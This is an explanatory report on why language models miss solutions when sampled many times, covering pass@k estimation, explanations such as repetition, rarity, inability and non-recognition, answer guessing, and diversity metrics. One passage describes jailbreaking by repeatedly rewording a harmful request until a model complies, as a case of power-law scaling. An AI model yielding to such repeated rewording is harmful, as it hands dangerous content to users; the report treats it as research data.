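# Do language models miss solutions because they repeat familiar reasoning? Explanations, evidence and measurement

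## How models sample reasoning, and what a missed solution is

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of writing, that continues text. Given a mathematics problem, it writes some working and then an answer. It makes random choices as it writes, so a second run on the same problem usually gives different working and sometimes a different answer. People therefore run a model many times on a hard problem and keep whatever succeeds. When every run fails, the record looks the same whether the solution is beyond the model or the runs kept following the same few lines of reasoning and never tried one that could work.

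### One token at a time

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it takes all the text so far, including the problem and its own earlier output, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results, which gives every token a positive probability. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the longer text.

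A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a parking lot that has three cars in it when two more arrive. Instead of replying "5" straight away, the model writes that there are three cars already, that two more arrive and that 3 + 2 = 5, and then gives the answer. A sample is one complete attempt, from the first token to the final answer.

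Temperature controls how varied the random draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1, they have about 91%, 7% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and about 52%, 28% and 20% at temperature 2. As the temperature falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the most probable token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer on every run.

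Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, but no temperature above zero removes a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a drawback, since a long tail of poor tokens can still be sampled, and notes that practitioners almost always add a cut-off. Top-k sampling keeps only a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9 or 0.95. With a threshold of 0.85, the third token in the example above is removed, and any solution that needs that token at that point has a probability of exactly zero. The solutions a model can produce therefore depend on its sampling settings as well as its training.

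Most tokens in a chain of thought complete the sentence in a way the earlier words already require, but a few determine where the argument goes next. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these "forking tokens" and gives connectives such as "Therefore" and "Since" as typical examples. Samples that differ at these tokens may contain different arguments, while samples that differ only at other tokens may contain the same argument in different words.

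The probability of a whole sample is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long text is very rare. A chain of 1,000 tokens, each with a 99% chance, comes up about once in 23,000 attempts. But a great many different texts may contain a correct solution, and the model's chance of solving the problem is the sum of all their probabilities.

### Using several samples together

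Majority voting, which Wang and colleagues introduced as self-consistency, samples several chains of thought independently and returns the most common final answer. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this method assumes different correct chains reach the same answer, while mistaken chains reach different ones. If 25 of 40 samples make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, majority voting returns that answer.

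Best-of-N draws N samples and uses a separate checker or a scoring rule to select one. Tree search writes several possible next steps for an unfinished chain of reasoning, scores them, and extends the promising ones, so many attempts share an opening.

Voting and best-of-N each select one answer, and both can discard a correct sample. Voting discards it when wrong answers outnumber it, and best-of-N can discard it when the checker scores it too low. For this reason, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measure the limit of what a model can solve by counting a problem as solved if any sample is correct, whether or not a practical method would have selected that sample.

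### pass@k and how to estimate it

That measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. Let p be the chance that a single attempt at a given problem succeeds, under a fixed prompt and fixed settings. All k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, provided the attempts are independent, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

Nobody knows p, so researchers estimate pass@k from a finite batch. The crude way is to draw k samples and see whether any is right, but that gives a yes or a no and swings widely from one batch to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew a larger batch of n samples, counted the c correct ones, and used

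1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer.

If 2 of 32 samples are correct, the fraction of 8-sample subsets with no correct sample is C(30, 8)/C(32, 8). This simplifies to (24 × 23)/(32 × 31), or about 0.56, so the estimate of pass@8 is 0.44.

Putting the observed success rate, 2/32, in place of p in the first formula gives 0.40. Chen and colleagues showed that this method underestimates pass@k on average, even when n is more than five times k. Their own estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many batches. This is because any particular group of k samples is all wrong with probability (1−p)^k, so the expected share of all-wrong groups is also (1−p)^k. The same batch also gives estimates of pass@k for every k up to n,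 without running the model again.

When c is zero, the estimator returns zero for every k. That estimate summarizes the batch correctly, but it can't distinguish a p of 1% from a p of one in a billion.

Over a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems, pass@k is the average across the problems, and it behaves differently from pass@k on any one problem. If one problem has p = 50% and another has p = 0.1%, their average single-attempt success is about 25%. A single problem with p = 25% would have a pass@8 of 90%, but the average pass@8 of the pair is about 50%, because eight attempts almost always solve the first problem and almost never solve the second. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) work out the general case in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. On each problem the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with k, but the benchmark average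 can improve far more slowly if enough problems have a very small p. For instance, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k+1), so one problem in ten is still unsolved after nine attempts, and one in a hundred after 99. A rising benchmark average therefore does not mean that every unsolved problem is getting closer to a solution.

### Blind spots: unsampled and unreachable solutions

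In this report, a blind spot is a problem or an approach that a model's attempts keep missing, whatever the cause. An approach is the strategy behind a solution, as distinct from its wording, notation or layout. *Blind Spot Navigation in Large Language Model Reasoning with Thought Space Explorer* (Zhang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) helped bring the term "blind spot" into use in this literature.

A blind spot can be either an unsampled solution or an unreachable one. An unsampled solution is one that the model has a usable probability of producing but has not produced in its attempts so far. An unreachable solution is one that the model would not produce in any realistic number of attempts under the stated conditions, which include the prompt, the temperature, any cut-off, the permitted length and the available tools.

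The word "realistic" is necessary because softmax gives every token a positive probability, so with no cut-off every finite text, including the correct solution, has some chance of appearing. Yue and colleagues note that with an astronomically large k, even drawing tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore set a threshold and count a question as accessible to a model if p, under the stated decoding settings, exceeds a chosen small number. Some threshold is needed to make "the model cannot solve this" a testable claim, but its value is a convention, and a researcher who can run a million attempts will set it lower than one who can run a hundred.

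A run of failures limits p less than people tend to assume. If a model fails six times in a row, p could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues give the upper bound on p after n failures and no successes as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If p were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. The table applies both formulas to runs of four different lengths.

| Attempts (k) | Chance that all fail if p = 10% | If p = 1% | If p = 0.1% | Largest p compatible with k failures (95%) |
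|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 94% | 99% | 39% |
| 32 | 3% | 72% | 97% | 9% |
| 132 | under 0.01% | 27% | 88% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 37% | 0.3% |

The row for 132 attempts matches the number of tries that the research group Epoch AI gave a handful of problems in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). When p = 1%, a model still has about a 27% chance of failing all 132 attempts. Epoch AI acknowledges that runs like these cannot distinguish a p of zero from a small one, and offers a rough model of how small values arise. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. Then p is 1 in 1,024, and the model needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach, which seems fair because the model can do every step.

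Some terms in the field imply more than this arithmetic supports. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, use "k-rollout unsolvable problems" for those with no correct answer in k attempts ("rollout" is another word for a sample). The term works as the practical measure they intend, but "unsolved at k" would describe the observation better. Ni and colleagues go further and take consistent failure under a vast sampling budget as a sign that a problem lies beyond the model's "intrinsic reasoning boundary". This inference gets stronger as the budget grows, but no finite budget can rule out a small chance of success, and the inference holds only for the prompt and settings used.

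A problem can also be counted as solved when the model's reasoning was wrong. In mathematics the checker usually looks only at the final answer, and a faulty chain of thought can end in the right number. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a thousand random guesses have a 63% chance of hitting it at least once. Yue and colleagues raise this problem and check some of the successful chains by hand because of it. At least on problems with guessable answers, a correct answer at large k is therefore weaker evidence of a reachable solution than one at small k.

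Two models with the same p can fail for different reasons. One might try the workable approach in only 2% of its attempts but succeed half the time when it does. Another might try it in every attempt but make an error 99 times out of 100. Both have p = 1%, and each has about a 27% chance of failing 132 attempts in a row. A hint that names the approach would raise the first model's success rate to 50% and do nothing for the second. pass@k is the same for both because it depends only on whether attempts succeed, not on how they differ.

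### Three meanings of "prior thought patterns"

Zhang and colleagues write that surplus chains "tend to repeat prior thought patterns". "Prior" can refer to three things, and arguments about repetition often switch between them.

Familiar reasoning can refer to patterns learned in training, which make some ways of starting a problem likely and others rare. Yue and colleagues discuss this as the pretrained prior. They think it helps by steering the model towards sensible text, since a search through all possible sequences of tokens would be hopeless, but also makes unfamiliar approaches hard to find.

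It can also refer to the earlier steps in the same chain. If a model begins a geometry problem by setting up coordinates, it computes every later token from text that includes them, so its next steps will tend to use them. Ni and colleagues describe an acute form of this in diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens out of order. If the surrounding text is already there, a word such as "Therefore" only has to fit the gap and can no longer lead the reasoning in a different direction. A new sample avoids this effect because it starts from the problem alone.

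It can also refer to the other samples drawn for the same problem. In ordinary repeated sampling, these don't influence one another, because no sample contains the text of any other. They may still look alike because the same model produced them from the same prompt, and what they share comes from training. The formula (1−p)^k holds however alike they are. If the model heavily repeats an approach that fails on a problem, p is small for that problem. When a method pastes earlier attempts into the prompt or continues many attempts from a shared opening, the other attempts become earlier text. The samples are then no longer independent, and the formula no longer applies.

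This distinction affects what counts as evidence. Even if a chain cannot abandon its first step, fresh samples may not take the same step. Similarly, a model with strong habits from training may still reason in quite varied ways on a particular problem.

When a model fails a problem on every attempt, how often is that because it keeps trying a few familiar approaches and never samples another that it could carry out? How often is the solution out of reach however an attempt begins?

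## Four explanations of why models miss solutions

Researchers explain missed solutions in four ways. The repetition explanation is that a model's attempts keep returning to the same few approaches and never reach the one that works. The rarity explanation is that the model can produce the solution, but so rarely that nobody has drawn enough samples to find it. The inability explanation is that the model lacks an idea that the solution needs, or has the idea but cannot carry it out. The non-recognition explanation is that the model writes a correct line of reasoning, but a vote, a scoring model or the model itself discards it. The remedies are new prompts for repetition, more computing for rarity, more training for inability, and better checking for non-recognition.

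### Repetition

Zhang and colleagues picture all the valid lines of reasoning for a task as one space. The reasoning chains a model has already written cover only part of it. Most methods stay inside that part because they either pick the best of several chains or extend a promising one. If none of the existing chains contains a workable solution, these methods won't find one.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question about how to build a specialty industry in Portland. One chain of reasoning starts from the city's coffee culture and ends with a coffee industry. Another starts from the drone competitions held there and ends with a drone logistics business. A method that picks between chains will choose coffee over drones, and a method that extends a chain will go from coffee to coffee bottles. Neither produces the idea of delivering coffee by drone, which combines a piece of each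 chain. Their method therefore builds new steps from pieces of existing chains.

They write that generating more chains does not let a model conceive of anything it had not thought of before. This claim is too strong for independent samples, since any of them could start with coffee, drones or something else, but it is more plausible for extension and tree search. The Portland question has no right answer, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't show how often a model misses a checkable solution in this way.

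Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, attribute the habit of repeating familiar reasoning to training. Developers usually fine-tune models for reasoning on data that pairs each problem with a single worked solution. A model trained this way learns to use the standard method and seldom writes another, even where several would work. Ju and colleagues add that this also hampers reinforcement learning, which has to start from the approaches the model already tries.

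Part of their evidence comes from a public training set of 53,125 mathematics problems with 16 long solutions each. They took 10,000 of the problems, dropped solutions that were too long or incomplete, and kept the 1,600 problems that still had at least ten solutions. A language model then read summaries of the solutions and judged that, for 58% of these problems, every solution followed essentially the same strategy. Some problems may have only one sensible approach, though, and the filter may have removed some of the unusual solutions.

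Ju and colleagues also tested the training explanation directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 300 worked solutions, using either one solution to each of 300 problems or three different solutions to each of 100. The two versions did about equally well on a single attempt, but the one trained on several solutions per problem had a 2.8% higher pass@16 on average across three mathematics benchmarks. That pattern fits the repetition view, because the individual attempts are no better but they overlap less. The gain is small, however, and the two training sets also differed in how the problems were selected. Ju and colleagues chose the 100 problems for having varied solutions and drew the 300 at random.

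### Rarity

Unlimited samples would solve every problem, so the case for rarity depends on how many a practical number would solve. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Large Language Monkeys* by drawing 10,000 samples per problem on school mathematics, competition mathematics, competitive programming and formal proofs, and 250 per problem on real software bugs. They call the share of problems that at least one sample solves "coverage", which is the same as pass@k averaged over a benchmark.

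With more samples, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02% of the competitive-programming problems in CodeContests to solving 7.1%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, solved 82.9% of 128 problems from the MATH benchmark with 100 samples each, and 98.4%, all but two, with 10,000. On all five tasks, open models with many samples overtook a single attempt by GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time. Models in the same family had coverage curves with similar shapes and differed mainly in how many samples they needed to reach a given coverage. That is what one would expect if the weaker models could produce much the same solutions as the stronger ones, but with lower probability.

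The best evidence for rarity comes from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. In 10,000 attempts per problem, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached the expected answer at least once on all but one of 128 problems, and the answer key for that one was wrong. Brown and colleagues also read 105 chains of reasoning in which the smaller Llama model reached the expected answer, and judged over 90% valid. On problems where the model reached that answer in at most a tenth of its samples, they read 15 chains and judged 11 sound. Three of the other four came from a problem with a wrong answer key.

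Coverage typically grows slowly, following what Brown and colleagues model as a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain where the power law comes from. Let f(p) describe how a benchmark's problems are spread over values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. After k attempts, the unsolved share is the average of (1−p)^k over all the problems. For small p, (1−p)^k is close to 1 when p is well below 1/k and close to 0 when p is well above it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. Now suppose that near zero f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. The share of problems below 1/k is then (C/b)·k^(−b), and an exact calculation gives

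unsolved share ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only changes the constant. Schaeffer and colleagues prove the converse as well, under mild conditions: if a benchmark average follows a power law, its problems must be spread in this way near zero.

With exponent b, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a similar model to the data of Brown and colleagues and found an exponent of about 0.35. At that value, each halving takes about seven times as many samples as the one before.

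The explanation also accounts for an exception. Schaeffer and colleagues studied jailbreaking, where someone keeps rewording a harmful request until a model complies. For most models the average success rate followed a power law, but for Llama 3 8B it rose faster. As the theory requires, that model had no tail of very resistant requests, and every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

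However, a good fit does not show that solutions to the remaining problems are rare rather than impossible for the model, because Schaeffer and colleagues' fitting method already assumes a small chance of success. When a problem has had no successes in N samples, the method places its p between 0 and 1/N.

The shape of the curve can't separate rarity from repetition either. Levi also tried a version in which attempts are correlated and each adds less than the one before. The i-th attempt counts as i^(−κ) of a fresh attempt, where κ sets how fast the value declines. With κ = 0.5, a hundred attempts are worth about 19 independent ones. This version fits the same curves well when k is large, but Levi offers it only as a description of the curve. Even when samples are independent, a model that keeps repeating a failing approach has a small p, and its curve looks exactly as the rarity view predicts.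 The curve therefore can't show why p is small or whether a different prompt would raise it.

A later paper by Levi, *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), works out how training changes the tail of very hard problems. It uses a simple linear model that makes one prediction per question, and an attempt succeeds if a noisy target lands close enough to the prediction. Failures have two sources: the model's own error, which shrinks with more training data, and a built-in difficulty that doesn't. Each source has its own exponent, and the smaller one determines how fast pass@k improves. More training therefore makes each extra sample more useful until the built-in difficulty dominates, after which compute is better used for sampling. This setting is much simpler than a language model writing a proof, although Levi found similar behaviour in a small experiment with GSM8K. The result means that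 a solution's rarity depends on the model and its stage of training.

### Inability

Brown and colleagues ran eight Pythia models, with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, on CodeContests. None of them solved a single problem, even with 10,000 samples per problem. For any one model and problem, that puts p, the chance that a sample is correct, below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training.

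On the inability view, such problems form a core that stays unsolved however many samples are drawn. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) models this core as a share π₀ of problems with p = 0, so pass@k levels off at 1 − π₀ as k grows. Levi's 2024 model has a similar ceiling. In practice, p = 0 has to mean that p is too small to matter.

Too few attempts can make such a core appear where none exists. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026) reports on a model that trained on its own checked answers in a small formal language. Some types of problem seemed impossible for it, with no successes in three to five tries, but the same types had success rates of 5% to 38% in larger tests. If the true rate is 5%, five tries all fail 77% of the time. The paper did find a real limit on problems the model could partly solve, where neither more selection nor more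 self-training helped beyond a certain success level.

Inability covers two deficits, one of which is a missing idea. *Learning to Reason with Insight for Informal Theorem Proving* (2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 could state the key insights for competition problems before solving them. An LLM judge found that they mostly guessed one or two easy ideas and missed the central techniques. However, the models answered without an extended chain of thought, and a model that cannot name a technique at the start may still find it while working on the problem.

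The other deficit is in execution. *ResearchGym* (2026) sets AI agents research tasks from machine learning with the original method withheld, and in some runs it gives the agent a short description of the method's core idea. In one such run, the agent's plan restated the idea correctly, but the method's central data generator never produced anything, and the run scored 71 against 4,101 for the best known result. In another, the agent built a faithful version of the method but ran out of time after five of ten sub-tasks, and it did about as well as the best run without the description. Two runs on long engineering tasks show only that an agent can have the idea and still fail.

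van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, supply hints in measured amounts. They put part of a correct solution in the prompt, without the final answer, and increase the part step by step. In one version they show the opening of the solution, and in another they show all of it with a random share of the words masked. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount revealed, even for models that score almost nothing unaided. On GSM8K, a series of models trained with increasing amounts of computing stayed near zero until the second-largest training budgets. With half the words visible, all but the smallest scored above 7%.

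When van Adrichem and colleagues showed models only the first part of a worked solution, accuracy changed little until that part covered most of the solution. If the models lacked only a starting idea, an opening that contained it should have raised accuracy early. The slow rise fits better with models going wrong at many points in a solution. However, the opening of a worked solution does not always contain its key idea, and grade-school problems often have no single key idea.

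Inability can also explain why failed attempts look alike. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) hypothesizes that the results of AI research agents vary most on tasks at the edge of their ability. Under this hypothesis, every run finds the same best solution on tasks far below an agent's ability and fails in the same way on tasks far above it. The similarity is then a symptom of inability, not the cause of failure that the repetition view takes it to be. Similar failed attempts are therefore weak evidence that repetition caused the failures until someone shows that a different approach would have worked for that model.

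### Non-recognition

A model that returns one answer has to both find a correct solution and choose it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Brown and colleagues compared coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, with the accuracy of three ways of choosing an answer: a majority vote, a reward model (a second model that scores each sample), and a vote weighted by those scores. As the number of samples grew from 100 to 10,000, coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points, while the accuracy of the method that improved most rose from 40.5% to 41.4%.

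Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving as the number of samples grows. The most common answer eventually becomes the one the model is most likely to give, so if that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose 30% of samples give the right answer to a problem and 40% give the same wrong answer. Ten samples include the right answer 97% of the time, but a vote over a thousand is almost never right. If no single wrong answer exceeded 10%, the right answer would win that vote nearly every time with the same 30%.

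Voting has a ceiling, which Bay and Yearick call the modal ceiling, equal to the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct. They measured it on published samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, with 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, but voting was right on only 45% and levelled off after about 64 samples. The 256 attempts at a typical problem were spread over the equivalent of about 13 equally common answers. From figures like these, Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer, which is harder than producing one.

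Another of their results is not evidence for repetition, though it is easy to misread that way. They calculate that n attempts at each problem give as much information about a benchmark's average as n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent attempts, where ρ is the correlation between the success of two attempts at the same problem. In the data of Brown and colleagues, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts per problem gave about as much information as two independent ones. The correlation arises because some problems are easier than others. On a given problem, the small Llama model's success rate hardly changed across five separate batches of 256 attempts, as one would expect if the attempts were independent. The correlation makes the average score harder to estimate, but it doesn't change the chance of solving a particular problem. It also doesn't show whether the 256 attempts used one approach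 or twenty.

Voting cannot explain a failure when every sample is wrong, because there is no right answer to pick. A model can also fail to recognise a mistake, or a good plan, while it is still writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models recognise mistakes by placing the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. Nothing else differs, so a model that corrects the user's error but not its own must have had the knowledge it needed.

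Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate at correcting its own errors to its success rate at correcting the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training.

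Those errors were planted, and the figures for natural errors are much lower. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as someone else's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on how many they had the knowledge to fix. The blind spot also nearly disappears in reasoning models, which learn from long chains of thought that include false starts and corrections. Tsui attributes this to the training data, since ordinary fine-tuning sets contain almost no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a correction. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from a reasoning set cut the blind spot by 76%.

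Models can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a plan that would have worked. *QED* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating models for writing proofs, lists this among the failures seen during development. A model reaches a hard step and switches to a plan that differs only on the surface, because it cannot tell a fixable error from a hopeless approach. A reader of the transcript would see the model circling through similar ideas and might blame repetition, although the cause was the model's misjudgement of its own plan. The description gives no count of how often this happens.

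### Correct answers that are only guesses

All of these figures depend on what counts as a solution. Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025), in *Keep Guessing?*, suspected that part of the growth in pass@k comes from lucky guesses at common answers. They tested this with a baseline that submits the k most frequent answers in the MATH training set for every problem, without using the question. They compared it with Brown and colleagues' samples for the same 128 MATH problems, using up to 1,000 attempts.

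At k = 1,000, the baseline solved 73% of the problems and Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved 97%. Ten samples from the model combined with 990 guesses from the list solved 91%, so replacing those guesses with 990 more samples from the model added only six points. Yona and colleagues infer that a model either knows the answer, in which case a few samples will show it, or does little better than an informed guess.

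Among the weak models, every Pythia model did worse than the list. Yona and colleagues then read ten chains in which Pythia-12B had reached the right answer and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one, about two cyclists riding towards each other, the model goes from 10 = 4x to x = 5, which happens to be the correct answer.

This changes the interpretation of the most dramatic evidence for rarity. Brown and colleagues report that Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, where a solution is a program that must pass a set of tests and there is no short list of answers to try. Less exposure to code may be part of the reason, as they suspect, but guessing would also produce this contrast.

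The evidence from stronger models holds up better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct solved about 89% of the problems the list left unsolved, even though the list has the advantage of never repeating an answer, while a model's samples often do, as Yona and colleagues acknowledge. The chains that Brown and colleagues read by hand were mostly valid, but they were on GSM8K, so we don't know how many of Llama's rare successes on MATH are real solutions. The same doubt applies to Bay and Yearick's gap between 88% and 45%. Some of those right answers probably came from faulty reasoning, and a good checker should have rejected them.

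### What each explanation predicts

All four explanations can be true, each of different problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct left 17% of its MATH problems unsolved after 100 samples and under 2% after 10,000, so most of the problems it missed at 100 samples either had solutions it rarely produced or were later answered by lucky guesses. On more than half of the problems in the same benchmark, the model produced the right answer at least once, but the selection method that improved results most still did not return it. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems, which looks like inability. The explanation can also depend on the model, since a weaker model may be unable to produce a solution that a stronger one produces rarely.

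The table gives the result each explanation predicts for four interventions. Inability has two rows because its two forms lead to different predictions. The predictions in the prompts column assume that the new wording does not give away the key idea, and those in the samples column count only solutions with sound reasoning.

| Explanation | Draw more samples | Vary the prompt | Supply the key idea | Improve selection |
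|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Little gain, because new samples reuse old approaches | Clear gain if the new prompts bring out other approaches | Large gain, if the model can carry the idea out | No gain while every sample is wrong |
| Rarity | Slow, steady gain, often following a power law across a benchmark | About the same gain as from extra samples | Depends on how many other hard steps remain | Needed to find the rare correct sample once it exists |
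| Inability: missing idea | Gains level off | No gain | Large gain | No gain |
| Inability: faulty execution | Gains level off | Little gain | Little gain, unless the hint includes much of the working | No gain |
| Non-recognition | More problems have a correct sample, but the returned answer stays the same or gets worse | Can help a vote by scattering the wrong answers | Helps if the right answer becomes the most common one | Large gain |

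A successful hint cannot distinguish repetition from a missing idea, because both explanations predict that it will work. The prompt column does distinguish them. If varied prompts that never mention the idea also recover the solution, the model already had the idea. Under the rarity explanation, how much a hint helps depends on how much of the solution it supplies. In Epoch AI's ten-step example, a hint that takes care of one step only doubles p, to 1 in 512. A dozen more samples would then almost certainly all fail, and someone could easily conclude that the model was unable to use the idea.

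## What diversity metrics can and cannot show

To test the repetition explanation, researchers have to decide whether two attempts at a problem follow the same approach. Most published measures of diversity use automated checks, such as whether two solutions share words or equations. These checks capture surface diversity, meaning differences in wording, notation or layout. The repetition explanation concerns approach diversity, meaning differences in strategy between correct solutions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, compared common measures with human judgements and found that the measures mostly track how a solution is written.

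### Shared words, meanings and equations

N-gram distance compares short runs of text. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or symbols, and a bigram is a run of two. If G(A) and G(B) are the collections of n-grams in two solutions, the distance is

d(A, B) = 1 − |G(A) ∩ G(B)| / |G(A) ∪ G(B)|,

which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for texts with no n-gram in common. Suppose one solution writes a line as y = mx + b and another writes it as mx − y + b = 0. If "mx" counts as one symbol, the first has four bigrams and the second has six, and the only one they share is "+ b". The distance is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89, although both describe the same line.

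Self-BLEU applies the same idea to a whole set of texts. BLEU is a score from machine translation that measures how many short word sequences in one text also occur in a group of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, wanted to detect text generators that had collapsed into writing a few similar sentences. They scored each text against all the others in its set and took the average:

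Self-BLEU(S) = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(sᵢ, S without sᵢ).

A higher Self-BLEU score means less diversity, so studies of reasoning often report 1 − Self-BLEU. The score depends heavily on the length of the word sequences it compares. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment with image captions, the same plain language model scored 0.916 with two-word sequences and 0.408 with five-word sequences.

Cosine distance is meant to capture meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between two solutions is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

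d(A, B) = 1 − E(A)·E(B) / (‖E(A)‖ ‖E(B)‖).

Changing a word to a synonym should barely move a solution's vector. But a single vector represents the whole solution, and solutions to the same problem share a topic, so their vectors can be close even when their methods differ. Ju and colleagues computed the distance between vectors for 8,986 pairs of long solutions to 100 problems, and nearly all the values fell between 0 and 0.04. One pair answered a question about the constant term of a sum of products of polynomials. The first solution expanded everything, while the second multiplied only the constant terms. Their distance was 0.015, smaller than for most pairs in the sample.

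The share of distinct equations is specific to mathematics. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) introduced it as a measure of logical diversity. A program extracts every equation from a set of solutions and divides the number of different equations by the total:

D = (number of unique equations) / (number of equations).

Two copies of a solution with five equations score 5/10, or 0.5. Rearranging every equation in the second copy raises the score to 1 without changing the approach. The score also falls as the set grows (eight identical copies score 1/8), so only sets of the same size can be compared fairly.

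*DSDR* (2026) uses a related equation score to reward diversity during training and describes the score as robust to paraphrase. It is robust to rewording the prose between equations, which leaves the formulas unchanged, but not to rewriting the formulas themselves.

### Matching summarised steps

Ju and colleagues designed Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD) to compare the steps of two solutions instead of their full texts. A language model, Qwen3-14B, first summarises each solution in three to five steps. The instructions ask it to leave out particular numbers but to name the method, so "Combine the individual rates to find the total work rate" is acceptable and "Calculate 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2" is not. An embedding model then turns each step into a vector. For every step in the solution with fewer steps, the program finds the closest step in the other solution, and RPD is the average of these smallest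 distances:

RPD(A, B) = (1/m) Σᵢ minⱼ (1 − cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)),

where A has m steps, no more than B. If A has three steps whose closest matches in B are at distances 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, the score is 0.25. The order of the steps makes no difference.

Matching the shorter solution's steps against the longer one's keeps the score low when one solution is only a more detailed version of the other. But the score is also low when the longer solution contains every step of the shorter one and adds the step that makes it a different approach, a drawback that Ju and colleagues don't discuss.

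RPD spreads pairs out much more than cosine distance does. It gave the two constant-term solutions a distance of 0.259, higher than 87% of pairs. To test whether high scores marked real differences, Ju and colleagues used each method to choose the two most different solutions to each of 100 problems. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' outputs, then decided whether the two used different strategies. It judged the strategies different in 53% of the pairs chosen by RPD, 48% of those chosen by cosine distance between whole summaries, 44% of those chosen by a language model, 40% of those chosen by cosine distance between full texts, and 27% of random pairs.

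On 100 pairs that people had labelled, the judge recognised 41 of the 50 pairs with different reasoning, but also called 13 of the 50 same-reasoning pairs different. A method that always chose two solutions with the same approach would therefore score about 26%, almost exactly what random choice scored. If the judge made errors at the same rates in the main test, RPD actually found a different pair for about 48% of problems and full-text cosine distance for about 25%. RPD still beats full-text distance after this correction, but its five-point lead over whole summaries could be due to chance in a test of 100 problems. The judge also read step summaries alongside the full solutions, which may have favoured methods that work from summaries.

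### What people count as a different approach

Lee and colleagues wrote a definition of "approach", which these scores lack, and asked people to apply it. Two correct solutions to the same problem follow different approaches if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects. They may use different mathematical tools, such as algebra and geometry. They may set up the problem differently, for example if one defines an auxiliary function and the other substitutes directly. Or they may take different viewpoints, such as coordinate geometry and classical geometry without coordinates.

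Lee and colleagues then built a test set of 80 pairs of solutions, four for each of 20 problems from the training portion of the MATH benchmark. They checked the reasoning as well as the final answers in the solutions, which three open base models had written. They kept a problem only if one model's solutions supplied two pairs with the same approach and two with different approaches. Seventeen graduate students with engineering-related degrees labelled the pairs. Two students judged each pair without seeing the labels Lee and colleagues had used to balance the set.

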